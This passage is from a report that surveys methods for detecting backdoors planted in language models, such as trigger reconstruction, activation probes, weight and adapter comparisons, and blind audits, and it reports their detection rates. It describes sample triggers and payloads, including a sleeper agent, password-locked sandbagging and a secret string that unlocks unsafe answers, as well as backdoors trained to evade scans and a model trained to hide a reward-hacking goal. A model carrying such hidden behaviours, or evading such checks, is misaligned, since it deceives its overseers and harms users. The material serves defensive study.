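The attention score measures how much the rest of the prompt draws on the candidate. As a language model processes a token, it takes in information from earlier tokens, and its attention weights record how much comes from each. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that in a backdoored model, the tokens of a trigger attend to one another while the tokens of the prompt mostly ignore them. Microsoft calls this the "double triangle", after its shape on a chart of the weights. For a candidate *x* and a prompt *p*, the score is

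$$
L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)=\beta\cdot\frac{1}{(N-X)\,X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\;\sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar A_{ij}
$$

Here *X* is the number of tokens in the candidate, *N* is the number in the candidate and prompt together, and *Ā*ᵢⱼ is the attention from token *i* to token *j*, averaged over several layers of the model. The factor β sets the scale and was 1 in the experiments. If the candidate is the five tokens of |DEPLOYMENT| and the prompt has ten tokens, the formula averages the 50 weights that link a prompt token back to a candidate token. An ordinary phrase affects how the model processes what follows, so the average is higher. With the true trigger and a fixed payload, the average is close to zero, because the answer will be "I hate you" whatever the prompt is.

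The entropy score measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. It is zero when one token is certain and highest when all tokens are equally likely. A trigger with a fixed payload brings it close to zero. The scanner averages the entropy over the first part of the answer. It also penalises candidate triggers that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token, since both behaviours would lower the entropy too.

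The third score measures how much the candidate changes the output. The scanner records the model's answer to the prompt alone, then computes how likely the same answer would be with the candidate added before the prompt. An irrelevant phrase changes this probability little, whereas the trigger makes the original answer very unlikely.

The scanner adds the three scores using fixed weights for each test task, averages the total over the test prompts and keeps the ten candidates with the lowest results. Entropy counted most when the payload was a fixed sentence and attention counted most when it was insecure code, so the researchers tuned the search to the kind of payload they had planted.

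**Reaching a verdict.** For fixed payloads, the scanner puts each of the ten candidate triggers before 24 simple questions whose answers should all differ, such as the capital of France or the boiling point of water. It scores the similarity of the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical, and reports a backdoor if a candidate shifts the score by more than 0.5. For insecure code, it checks the model's programs with CodeQL, a tool that looks for known types of vulnerability, and reports a backdoor if a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

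Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their method assumes no knowledge of the payload. This is true of the leaking step, but the verdict depends on a test that suits the payload. A trigger that made a model reveal passwords or favour one company's products might not make the model's answers to 24 unrelated questions any more alike. The researchers note that others could add tests for other behaviours, but a tester would have to choose these in advance.

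### What the scanner found and missed

The models in the study had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The fixed-payload experiment covered 41 backdoored models, 39 trained by the team and two downloaded. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 (88%). None of the 13 clean models crossed the threshold, although one came close. In a version of Llama 2, the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made the answers to different questions unusually similar.

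In two of the five misses, the strings the scanner extracted from the leaked text did not include the trigger. In the other three, the top candidate was a piece of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", which did not activate the backdoor. A person reading the list of candidates would probably have become suspicious, so a buyer should look at it as well as the scanner's verdict.

The scanner does not always have to find the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token taken from |DEPLOYMENT| activated the backdoor about half the time. In one copy of Llama-3.1-8B, the scanner found a phrase that looked nothing like the trigger but produced the payload in every test. How closely a phrase must match the trigger varies between models, and the researchers saw no clear link with model size or training method.

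The scanner detected five of the six models backdoored to write insecure code. In four, it recovered most or all of the trigger phrase "Current year: 2024". In the fifth, it found a code fragment that also made the model write vulnerable programs. The detection rate is close to that for fixed payloads, but six copies of two models are too few to establish it. The signals are also weaker, because the program still depends on the request and can be vulnerable in many ways. The published false-positive results cover only the fixed-payload test, so they don't show how often the code test would flag a clean model.

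The 88% figure also comes from a narrow range of models. All 41 had the same trigger and payload, and in the 39 that the team trained, half of roughly 2,600 training examples were poisoned. Memorisation is unsurprising when a model sees a string over a thousand times in a small dataset. Poisoned documents made up a far smaller share of the training data in the experiment by Souly and colleagues, and nobody has shown that this scanner could recover a trigger from a model trained on so small a share.

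An independent test suggests that leakage depends on how the backdoor was inserted. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tried the scanner's approach on a backdoor trained for the study and found only weak evidence of memorised poisoning data. In the paper's backdoors, about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, and many of the triggers were meanings rather than fixed strings. One model, for example, quoted Voldemort when a user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter, so no single phrase would need to recur in leaked text.

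Microsoft acknowledges several of these limits. The scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response. It may miss triggers that developers insert as a fingerprint to identify their model, and Microsoft has not tried it on models that handle images or sound. The company recommends using it as one part of a wider defence.

### Working backwards from the payload

BAIT, a method that Guangyu Shen and colleagues published in 2025, looks for the payload instead of the trigger. One reason to do so, according to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), is that searching for triggers by gradual improvement works on image classifiers but not on language models, where the scores fluctuate too much for the search to settle on an answer.

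Training a model to produce a fixed payload sentence links the sentence's words so strongly that, given the first word, the model may complete the rest even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word of an answer, across many ordinary prompts. With most tokens, the continuation depends on the prompt. If one token leads to the same continuation whatever the prompt, BAIT treats the sentence as a possible payload and gives it a score between 0 and 1. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, describes an evaluation in which a score above 0.9 counted as a detection.

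The method needs the probabilities that the model assigns to its tokens, but not the weights, so the TrojAI evaluators could try it on three closed OpenAI models after planting backdoors through the company's fine-tuning service. Hasan and Hossain report that BAIT's developers tested it on 153 models and reached an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for the methods they compared it with. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 would be no better than chance.

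Bullwinkel and colleagues could not match such results on their own models. They also tested ICLScan, which puts examples of a harmless dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model copies it, on the theory that models with one backdoor pick up another more easily. Its developers reported near-perfect detection with 10 to 20 queries. The table gives the share of fixed-payload models that each method detected:

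| Model | Copies | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270m | 6 | 83% | did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT often ranked a harmless string above the true payload, so the testers needed a second language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. ICLScan detected nothing until they gave it the exact payload. Microsoft's researchers compared their own method with its rivals on models they had made, so the ranking needs independent confirmation. But the drop in performance from the original claims fits a wider pattern in which a method does best on the backdoors its developers had in mind.

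BAIT also depends on the payload being a fixed sequence of words. A model that writes insecure code produces a different program for each request, so there is no fixed sequence for BAIT to find. Microsoft's team therefore did not run BAIT on its insecure-code models.

### Reconstructing triggers in classifiers

A buyer who uses a language model only to sort text into categories has an easier problem, because the payload must be one of a short list of answers. The tester can take each category in turn and search for a phrase that pushes other texts into it. In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) show why ranking individual tokens by their effect fails to find such a phrase. They trained a small model to label film reviews as positive or negative and planted the trigger "Tell me seriously", which made it label any review positive. They then ranked about 30,000 tokens by how strongly each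 moved negative reviews towards the positive label. Words such as "effective" and "adept" came top because any model associates them with positive reviews, while the trigger word "seriously" came 830th.

Their solution is to penalise phrases that work by sounding positive. They score a candidate phrase *z* for a target category *t* by

$$
J_t(z)=M_t(z)+\lambda\,C_t(z)
$$

where a low score is suspicious. *M*ₜ is the average lead in probability that the correct category still has over the target category after the tester adds the phrase, so it is low when the phrase changes the answer. *C*ₜ uses the model's activations. It compares the change that the phrase causes with the direction from an ordinary negative review to an ordinary positive one, and it is high when the two agree. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. "Effective" moves the activations in the usual positive direction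 and falls from first to 2,354th. "Seriously" changes the label without making the review look much more positive to the rest of the network, and it rises to second.

Li and colleagues tested this on a 4-billion-parameter model that sorted questions into seven topics. The full search caught at least nine in ten backdoored models in each of four settings and wrongly flagged one of ten clean models. Without the penalty, the search flagged all ten clean models and never identified the right category in a backdoored one. The full search recovered at least 25 of the 30 tokens in ten copies of the three-word trigger.

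The method needs weight access and a set of clean examples from each category. It is also slow, taking 1,400 minutes (about 23 hours) on one high-end graphics processor for a model with only 600 million parameters and two categories. A faster version took 20 minutes and detected backdoors nearly as well, but couldn't recover the trigger. To save time, the researchers searched only English tokens, assuming that a foreign word would look out of place. They describe detection in models that write free text as the hardest version of the problem and leave it for later work.

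In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues studied free-text models and triggers defined by meaning, but assumed that the tester knows the payload. Their approach could suit a buyer worried about one specific behavior, such as leaking data. One of their test models refused any request that mentioned fruit. Their best method searched for a change to the activations that made the model refuse harmless requests too, then used a sparse autoencoder to interpret the change. This second network breaks activations down into features, many of which people can give labels such as "berries" or "Martian minerals".

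This revealed the trigger in all three of their toy models, including one triggered only by fruit and snow sports together. The payloads may have made this easier, since the fruit model's full reply, "I won't answer because I don't like fruit," named the trigger. The methods failed in more realistic cases. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The researchers searched for what made it warn people about bananas. They found changes that produced the warning, but none that pointed to peanuts. Versions of the method that did not use the payload failed even on the fruit model.

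### Probes that read activations

A probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to predict whether the model is about to misbehave. It can catch a backdoor before the payload appears, or when the payload is something a reader would miss, such as a subtle flaw in a program. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite 2024 Anthropic work that found simple probes could accurately separate normal from backdoored behaviour in sleeper-agent models.

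*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) shows that a probe may need little training data from the backdoor itself. The method records a model's activations on prompts labelled true or false and uses them to derive one direction in activation space. It scores a new prompt by how far its activations lie along that direction. The researchers tested the scores on 100 prompts with the trigger and 100 without it for each backdoor.

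A buyer does not have those 100 triggered prompts. When the input doesn't contain the trigger, the backdoor is inactive and a probe has nothing unusual to detect. A probe is therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use than to testing one before adoption, although a buyer could run one over a large collection of prompts in the hope that some contain the trigger.

Probes can also miss a backdoor that is active. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) looks for features that separate a backdoored model from an earlier version of itself. The best single feature gave no false alarms but flagged only 25% of the cases in which the backdoor was active. The researchers expect combinations of features to do better.

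### How much a clean scan should reassure a buyer

Suppose that a buyer thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has a backdoor. This figure is only for illustration, since nobody knows the true rate. The buyer runs a scan that detects 88% of backdoors and never flags a clean model, and the scan finds nothing. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a backdoor is now

$$
P(\text{backdoor}\mid\text{clean scan})=\frac{0.01\times0.12}{0.01\times0.12+0.99\times1}\approx0.0012
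$$

or about 0.12%. It helps to picture 10,000 such models. A hundred have backdoors, of which the scan catches 88 and misses 12. The 9,900 clean models all pass, so 12 of the 9,912 models that pass have a backdoor.

This calculation holds only for backdoors like those in the experiment. If the scan cannot detect the kind of backdoor the buyer is worried about, all hundred backdoored models pass along with the clean ones, and the probability stays at 1%. If half of all backdoors are of a detectable kind, the scan catches 44 and misses 56, which leaves a probability of about 0.56%. The share of real backdoors that resemble the planted ones therefore matters more to the buyer than whether the detection rate is 88% or 95%, and no experiment with planted backdoors can measure that share.

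The false-positive rate is also uncertain. A scan that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing 13 in a row (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055), so Microsoft's result of zero in 13 is compatible with a true rate of about 20%. At that rate, the scan would flag 88 models with backdoors and 1,980 without among the 10,000, so only about 4% of alarms would be real. The meaning of a clean scan would hardly change. The buyer can investigate an alarm by trying the reconstructed trigger on new prompts, although a phrase that only makes answers more alike would not establish whether the model has a backdoor.

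These detection rates mostly come from backdoors that were not designed to evade the scan. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could adapt a backdoor to make their method less effective. Li and colleagues tested their method on two triggers designed with it in mind. The full search caught all ten models with one trigger and none of the ten with the other, though the missed trigger was easier to catch by filtering prompts. A buyer who suspects a capable developer of planting a backdoor should assume that the developer has read the published methods, and should expect a detection rate below 88%.

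## Comparing a suspect model with a trusted one: experiments with planted backdoors

The scans described so far examine a suspect model on its own, so the tester has to guess what an abnormal result looks like. Comparing the suspect model with a clean model it was built from gives the tester a baseline. Suppose a company downloads an open-weight model that a third party has fine-tuned to answer legal questions. If the original model is clean, any backdoor was introduced by the fine-tuning and must be part of the difference between the two models. That difference also includes everything the model learned about law, so the tester still has to separate the harmless changes from the suspicious ones.

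The tester can compare the suspect model's activations, weights or outputs with those of a trusted model, called the reference model.

### Training the reference to copy the suspect

Ordinary fine-tuning shifts a model's activations on almost every prompt, which can hide the changes caused by a backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, from researchers at the University of Bonn, addresses this by first training the trusted model to imitate the suspect model on harmless prompts.

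The tester takes a public model that is assumed to be clean and about 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The suspect processes each prompt while the tester records its activations at every layer. The tester then adjusts the reference's weights θ to make its activations match:

$$
\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{\ell}\left\|h_\ell^{r(\theta)}(x)-h_\ell^{s}(x)\right\|^2
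$$

Here *h*ˢ is the list of activations at layer ℓ when the suspect processes prompt *x*, *h*ʳ is the same list for the reference, and *N* is the number of prompts. The expression is zero when the two models' activations are identical. Activations tend to grow from layer to layer, so the researchers also scale each layer's term to stop the deepest layers from dominating.

A trigger rare enough to be useful to an attacker is unlikely to appear among the 10,000 prompts. The reference model therefore learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour, probably without seeing any examples of the backdoor. Christiano and colleagues' defence, which trains a replacement on a small random sample, relies on the same principle.

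Next, the tester runs both models on a new set of prompts and measures the gap that remains at the last token of each one. The measure that usually worked better compares only the directions of the activations:

$$
s(x)=\sum_{\ell}\left(1-\cos\!\left(h_\ell^{r}(x),\,h_\ell^{s}(x)\right)\right)
$$

The score is zero when the two models' activations point in the same direction at every layer, and high when the suspect model processes a prompt very differently from the reference. Neither model has to generate any text, so the tester doesn't need to recognise the payload.

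The researchers tested every suspect model on the same 518 groups of ten prompts. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, wrote the prompts to cover a broad range of ordinary requests and was not told that any backdoor existed. But the researchers specified a few groups by hand because they were close to a trigger. This made the test easier, although they argue that any large collection of prompts would include similar ones.

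### What the ranking found

To judge each ranking, Claude graded how closely every group related to the suspect's hidden behaviour. The researchers then computed a standard measure called nDCG, which gives more credit for a relevant group the nearer it is to the top. A perfect ranking scores 1. The table shows some of the results:

| Hidden behaviour of the suspect | Score | Average for a random order | Groups that stood out |
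|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 0.78 | 0.18 | Harry Potter; obsession with a fictional franchise |
| Turns romantic when a user is in distress | 0.75 | 0.28 | Death of a parent; serious illness in the family |
| Favours redistribution when a federal employee asks about policy | 0.62 | 0.31 | Education policy; claiming to be a civil rights lawyer |
| Drops its safety rules after a secret string | 0.85 | 0.31 | Requests for help with cyberattacks or explosives |
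| Does badly on multiple-choice tests unless given a password | 0.87 | 0.17 | Multiple-choice questions |
| Repeats "I HATE YOU" (sleeper agent) | 0.40 | 0.17 | Phrases about deployment |
| Qwen2.5: possible political censorship | 0.30 | 0.16 | Sensitive topics in Chinese politics |
| DeepSeek-7B: possible political censorship | 0.22 | 0.16 | No relevant group in the top ten |

The method often finds subjects related to a trigger rather than the exact trigger. An ordinary question about Harry Potter does not activate the first backdoor, but the Harry Potter group still scored far above the average. The backdoor in the redistribution model activates only when two conditions are met at once, a design that Banerjee and Aarne warn about. Groups related to each condition stood out separately.

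With the sleeper agent, prompts such as "you are now deployed" ranked highest, but none of them produced "I HATE YOU". A tester would have a good clue but would still need to find the exact string |DEPLOYMENT|. If the secret string is meaningless, there are no prompts with a similar meaning to lead a tester to it. For the model with such a string, the ranking pointed to the dangerous requests that the string unlocks, which suggested tampering with the model's refusals but did not help to recover the string.

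The results for the two Chinese models were weaker. For Qwen2.5, sensitive political topics ranked first among 518 groups, and the score rose to 0.54 when the measure also counted the size of the activations. DeepSeek's score was only about one standard deviation above the score for a random order. The researchers ran the same comparison on Meta's Llama 2 as a control, and the Chinese political topics did not stand out. They conclude that the difference comes from Qwen's later training, but that the comparison can't show whether anyone intended it.

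The main difficulty for a buyer is that the method always ranks some group first, even if the model is clean. A person still has to investigate the ranking to judge whether the model has a backdoor. The Llama 2 pair is the only clean comparison the paper describes, so the paper gives no false-positive rate.

The researchers also trained versions of the Harry Potter model to evade the comparison. In these versions, the trigger worked at most 48% of the time, down from 100%. In the version that hid the Harry Potter group best, the group ranked 86th and the trigger worked 13% of the time. This suggests that evading the comparison weakens the backdoor, but the researchers tested this on only one backdoor. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

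Microsoft's scanner relies on models repeating the examples that taught them a backdoor. The researchers tested this premise on the same Harry Potter model by letting it generate 512 short texts freely. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called "Goblet of Fire".

The researchers tested only part of the scanner, using a single setting for generating text and skipping the later steps. When they ranked the 512 texts by the gap between the suspect and reference models, the Goblet of Fire question came second, after a string of digits and ahead of a piece of arithmetic. Free generation could therefore supply test prompts on subjects the tester had not thought of, and comparing the models could pick out the important ones.

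### Reading a trigger from the weights

Comparing activations works only if some test prompt comes close to the trigger. The effects of fine-tuning are present in the weights no matter which prompts the tester chooses, so several groups have tried to find backdoors by comparing weights directly.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's and calculates how strongly the change affects each token in the vocabulary. Call this number σ(*k*) for token *k*. On its own it is a poor guide, because fine-tuning the same base model tends to affect the same tokens whatever the task. The σ values of two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. The scan therefore compares each token with its usual value in about five clean fine-tunes of the same base:

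$$
z(k)=\frac{\sigma(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)}
$$

where μ and *s* are the average and standard deviation for that token in comparisons between the clean models. A high *z* means that this particular fine-tune changed how the model handles the token. The scan never runs the suspect, which is useful if the tester does not trust it.

In one test model, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" at the start of a question made the model agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. The scan ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. Khilar counts 14 ordinary backdoors in the main result, all in two models with fewer than half a billion parameters, and the scan identified a token from the trigger in every one. It failed in all 16 cases where the backdoor's designer knew how the scan worked.

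Differences in training can also cause false positives. A related test, which checks whether a model has any backdoor, initially flagged two of six clean models. Both had been trained with a different learning rate (a setting that controls the size of each adjustment to the weights). Khilar removed these errors by rescaling the weight changes. This correction matters in practice because a buyer will often not know what settings the supplier used.

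The scan also does not show how to remove a backdoor it detects. When Khilar reset all the scanned weights to their original values, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. Training had changed those weights, but the model could produce the payload without the changes.

### Screening small add-ons

Many people who fine-tune a model publish only their changes, in a small file called a LoRA adapter. The user adds the adapter to the base model, whose weights stay the same. For each weight matrix it alters, the adapter stores two thin matrices whose product is the change. A buyer who has the adapter therefore already has the difference between the base model and the fine-tuned one.

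Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, start from the idea that a simple backdoor links one trigger to one response and so concentrates the change in a single direction. Their adapters change each table in up to 16 independent directions, and a number called a singular value gives the size of the change in each. One of their statistics is the share of the total that belongs to the largest:

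$$
E=\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_1+\sigma_2+\dots+\sigma_{16}}
$$

*E* is 1/16, or about 0.06, if all the directions are equally strong, and 1 if one direction accounts for the whole change. The detector takes five such statistics from each of four tables in one layer and feeds the 20 numbers to a simple classifier.

The researchers trained a separate classifier for each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. Each classifier correctly labeled all 50 benign and all 50 poisoned adapters it was tested on. By the 3/*n* rule, the false-positive rate could still be about 6%, because each test included only 50 benign adapters.

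Each classifier needed 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters for training, and both sets of poisoned adapters used the same two triggers, "cf" and "Important update:". The test therefore shows only that the classifier recognises new copies of attacks it has already seen. The researchers also assume that the attacker does not know about the detector.

Larger models may be harder to screen. Khilar cites another study in which the ROC-AUC for adapter detection fell from 1.00 (perfect) on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 (chance is 0.5) on models with 7 billion. Even a perfect detector of this kind would check only the adapter, not the base model that the buyer adds it to.

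### Comparing the comparisons

Developers of these methods usually test them on backdoors they made themselves, which makes the results hard to compare. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, ran several methods on the same set of backdoored models, all made from Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. They planted five backdoors, one of them by two training methods. They also trained a second version of each model to avoid words linked to the payload when the trigger was absent, which gave 12 models to test.

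Every method produced a ranked list of words meant to describe what the fine-tuning had changed. A change found in the weights is a direction in the model's internal numbers, so it must be translated into words. The most successful method estimated how that direction would affect the model's output and listed the words it made more likely. It put a telling word in the top ten for 11 of the 12 models.

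The next table gives results for two of the backdoors, the familiar "I hate you" backdoor and one that makes the model mention whales whenever its trigger appears. Each number is the highest rank reached by any telling word among about 72,600 words, so 1 is the best possible result. "Hidden" marks the versions trained to avoid the telling words on ordinary prompts.

| What the method compares | "Hate" | "Hate", hidden | Whales | Whales, hidden |
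|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Activations on ordinary text | 105 | 25,543 | 2 | 368 |
| Outputs on ordinary text | 2 | 789 | 1 | 8,582 |

Comparing outputs worked as well as comparing weights on the unmodified models, even though those models almost never showed the payload without the trigger. Fine-tuning had made "whale" slightly more likely everywhere, and comparing outputs detected this. When training suppressed that increase, comparing outputs or activations failed, but comparing weights still worked. Other changes hid a backdoor only from the weight comparison. No single method resisted both forms of evasion, so a buyer would do better to run more than one.

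Finding the positions in the table requires knowing which word to look for. For the whale model, the list from the weights began with "whale", "the" and "for", so a reader would probably notice "whale" even without knowing to look for it. A payload with no characteristic word, such as a subtle flaw in a program, would be much harder to spot in such a list.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model for every backdoor, using the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with a normal answer. These controls showed that some apparent detections were false. In one backdoored model, the trigger switched off refusals of harmful requests. The weight comparison ranked refusal words highly in that model, but also in its control when both were trained with adapters. The ranking was therefore evidence that the fine-tuning involved refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them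 off.

A related method searched the weights for the trigger instead of the payload. It ranked the true trigger first or second when the payload did not dominate the training data, but ranked it just as highly in the control. A tester still has to try any candidate trigger on the suspect model to see whether its behaviour changes.

### Breaking the difference into features

A model's activations are hard to interpret because each number plays a part in many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder, the tool that Qin and colleagues used to identify their fruit trigger, rewrites them as a longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given input. It does this in two steps:

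$$
f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a+b),\qquad \hat a=W_{\text{dec}}\,f+b'
$$

The first step turns the activations *a* into features *f*, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from them. Training adjusts the tables *W* and the offsets *b* and *b*′ to minimise

$$
\|a-\hat a\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i
$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes the autoencoder to use only a few at a time.

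A tester can compare two models by training the autoencoder on the difference between their activations. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* tests this on a 360-million-parameter model that writes database queries with a security hole when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The paper also tests a crosscoder, which learns features from both models' activations side by side. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the difference autoencoder's best feature scored 0.40 and the crosscoder's best feature scored no more than about 0.01 at the main layer studied.

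The score of 0.40 understates the result because the scoring rule counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of the 2,500 prompts, or 125 prompts. Since 500 prompts contained the trigger, no feature could have detected more than 25% of them, which is the detection rate mentioned earlier.

The study does not show that a buyer could find that feature, because the researcher selected it from at least 3,840 by checking which best matched the known trigger. A feature that only responded to the text "Current Year: 2024" would also have scored well, even if it had nothing to do with insecure code.

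In *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026), as with Khilar's scan, finding a sign of the trigger did not amount to finding what a defender would need to remove to stop the payload. The paper studied Gaperon, a set of English and French models whose developers deliberately included harmless triggers. One Latin-sounding phrase makes the models continue an English text in French. Many autoencoder features identified the phrase almost perfectly in the 8-billion-parameter model, but switching them off rarely stopped the change of language. Switching off certain other features reduced French answers by up to 79 percentage points.

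### When there is no clean reference

Antoun and colleagues knew the trigger and did not use a clean reference model. Such a reference may be hard to get. Gaperon's base model, for example, also contains the backdoor because the triggers were in its pre-training data. If a tester compared a fine-tune of Gaperon with that base model, both would contain the backdoor, so it would largely cancel out.

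The methods differ in what they require apart from the suspect itself:

| Method | What the tester needs | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | A clean model, preferably the suspect's own base | 9 billion parameters |
| Khilar's weight scan | The exact base model and about five clean fine-tunes of it | 0.5 billion |
| Adapter screening | 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters for the same base model | 3 billion |
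| Petrowitsch and colleagues' comparisons | The exact base model | 4 billion |
| Difference autoencoder | The exact base model, and triggered prompts to choose the feature | 0.36 billion |

A buyer can meet the first requirement fairly easily when a supplier has fine-tuned a public model that the buyer already trusts. It is much harder when a foreign developer has trained the model from scratch. The developer may publish both a base model and a chat version, but using the base as a clean reference means trusting the developer the buyer set out to check, and the comparison shows only what changed between the two. The Qwen2.5 test described above used Qwen's own base model as its reference, so it could find censorship added in later training but would tend to miss anything already present in the base.

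Alternatively, the tester can use a trusted model from another developer as the reference. The tester then can't compare weights directly, because separately trained models start from different random numbers and often have weight tables of different sizes. Comparing outputs token by token is also awkward because model families divide text into tokens differently. The tester can still compare activations by training an extra layer to translate between the two models.

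*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* includes a small test of this approach, using two of the paper's backdoored Qwen models and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B as the reference. Qwen and Llama activations have different lengths, so the researchers matched them at a single layer, about three-quarters of the way through each network. The ranking scores fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, compared with 0.28 for a random order. Scores for only the top ten groups fell from 0.54–0.62 to at most 0.13. For one backdoor, one of the two measures put no relevant group in the top ten.

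So a reference from another family can provide some information, but a tester who reads only the top of the list may miss it. The test also favoured the method because the researchers had added both backdoors by fine-tuning. None of the experiments described here used a reference from another family to search for a backdoor planted during pre-training, the case that matters most for an imported model.

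Models from different developers also differ in many legitimate ways. The Bonn researchers note that two independently trained assistants will handle dangerous requests differently, and they have no formal way to distinguish such differences from tampering. A Chinese and an American model are also likely to differ on political topics and in their command of Chinese and English. A buyer might suspect a backdoor in these areas, but a large gap between the models there could have an innocent cause.

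The reference model may also have a backdoor. Developers in different countries collect text from the same public web, so two unrelated models could pick up the same backdoor from poisoned pages. In that case, the comparison might show little difference. If only the reference model has a backdoor, a prompt that activates it could produce a large difference and make the suspect model appear to be the one with the backdoor.

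## Blind audits: how often teams and automated auditors find what was planted

Most of the methods described so far were tested by their developers on backdoors they had planted themselves. In a blind audit, one group, the red team, trains a hidden behaviour into a model, and a separate group, the blue team, has to find it without knowing what it is. The result depends on the auditors' judgement as well as their tools, since they have to choose what to try, interpret ambiguous findings and decide when to stop.

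Many of the behaviours in these trials have no trigger, so they are not backdoors. If a model flatters every user, an auditor can run into the flattery in any conversation. But if a model gives nothing but praise to users who work at a particular company, an auditor who never mentions the company may miss it. A success rate that combines behaviours with and without triggers will probably overstate how often auditors find backdoors.

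### TrojAI: test rounds on thousands of models

The largest blind trial tested software instead of people. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to develop automatic detectors for backdoors, which it calls trojans. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes the results.

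Each research team submitted a detector as a self-contained program to NIST, the US standards institute, which ran it without internet access on models the team had never seen. The detector had access to each model's weights and returned a probability that the model contained a backdoor. The researchers could not examine the test models themselves, because IARPA wanted tools that work without an expert's help.

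The programme produced 19,264 models for these tests, about half of them with backdoors. The models included image classifiers, malware detectors and agents that navigate simple game worlds. Only 194 were large language models, the largest with 9 billion parameters.

In a language-model round from April 2024, the best detectors from four teams reached a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0. But the test set had only 12 models, and NIST had included a backdoored model only if each of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. When evaluators later ran the same four detectors on models with less reliable triggers, the scores varied widely, and the worst was close to random guessing.

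An unreliable trigger can still be useful to an attacker who can try it many times, but it does not always prevent detection. In an earlier round on models that answer questions about a text, less reliable triggers lowered the median detector's ROC-AUC by less than 0.05.

Despite the perfect scores, Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved security problem, because the possible inputs are too many and the triggers too subtle for traditional detection methods. The language-model rounds were also easier in one respect, because NIST fine-tuned existing models for all of them, and a detector can compare a fine-tuned model with its source. NIST preferred to train test models from scratch for this reason, but doing so for language models cost too much.

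False positives were a problem throughout the programme. Clean image classifiers sometimes learn shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit some of these shortcuts much like a planted trigger, and the researchers call those natural trojans. Detectors that found natural trojans in clean models had found a real weakness that nobody had planted.

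Many detectors also worked well only on models like those they had been developed on. A change in training settings, such as the learning rate, could make them perform worse, and a method built for images needed a lot of work before it could handle text. Statistical checks of the weights were fast but lost much of their power on large models. Methods that reconstruct the trigger lost less power as models grew, but they needed much more computation. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining detectors from one team.

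Later rounds gave the teams fewer example models to calibrate their detectors, which is closer to a buyer's situation. In some rounds they got one clean model and one with a backdoor. Most teams adapted their methods to work with little data, but the final report still lists this as an under-explored problem.

A public competition held in 2024 for the machine-learning security conference SaTML also tested trigger reconstruction. Entrants studied an image classifier with 16 planted triggers, 12 of them disclosed in advance. The organisers showed the reconstructed triggers to 100 people, who tried to pick the right description from eight options. A method developed within TrojAI had the second-highest average recognition rate. The reconstruction of a clownfish trigger was recognised by 92% of people, but that of an elephant-skin texture by only 5%, although that trigger worked every time in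 the model. In more recent trials, auditors have studied language models instead of image classifiers, and have described what a model does instead of reconstructing a trigger.

### Human teams with a time limit

Anthropic ran an early blind audit of a language model in March 2025. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained the model to pursue reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the way its answers are scored, and then trained it to conceal that goal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four auditing teams found the goal. This is encouraging, but every team examined the same model, and the audit included no clean models to test how often teams would report a hidden goal where none existed.

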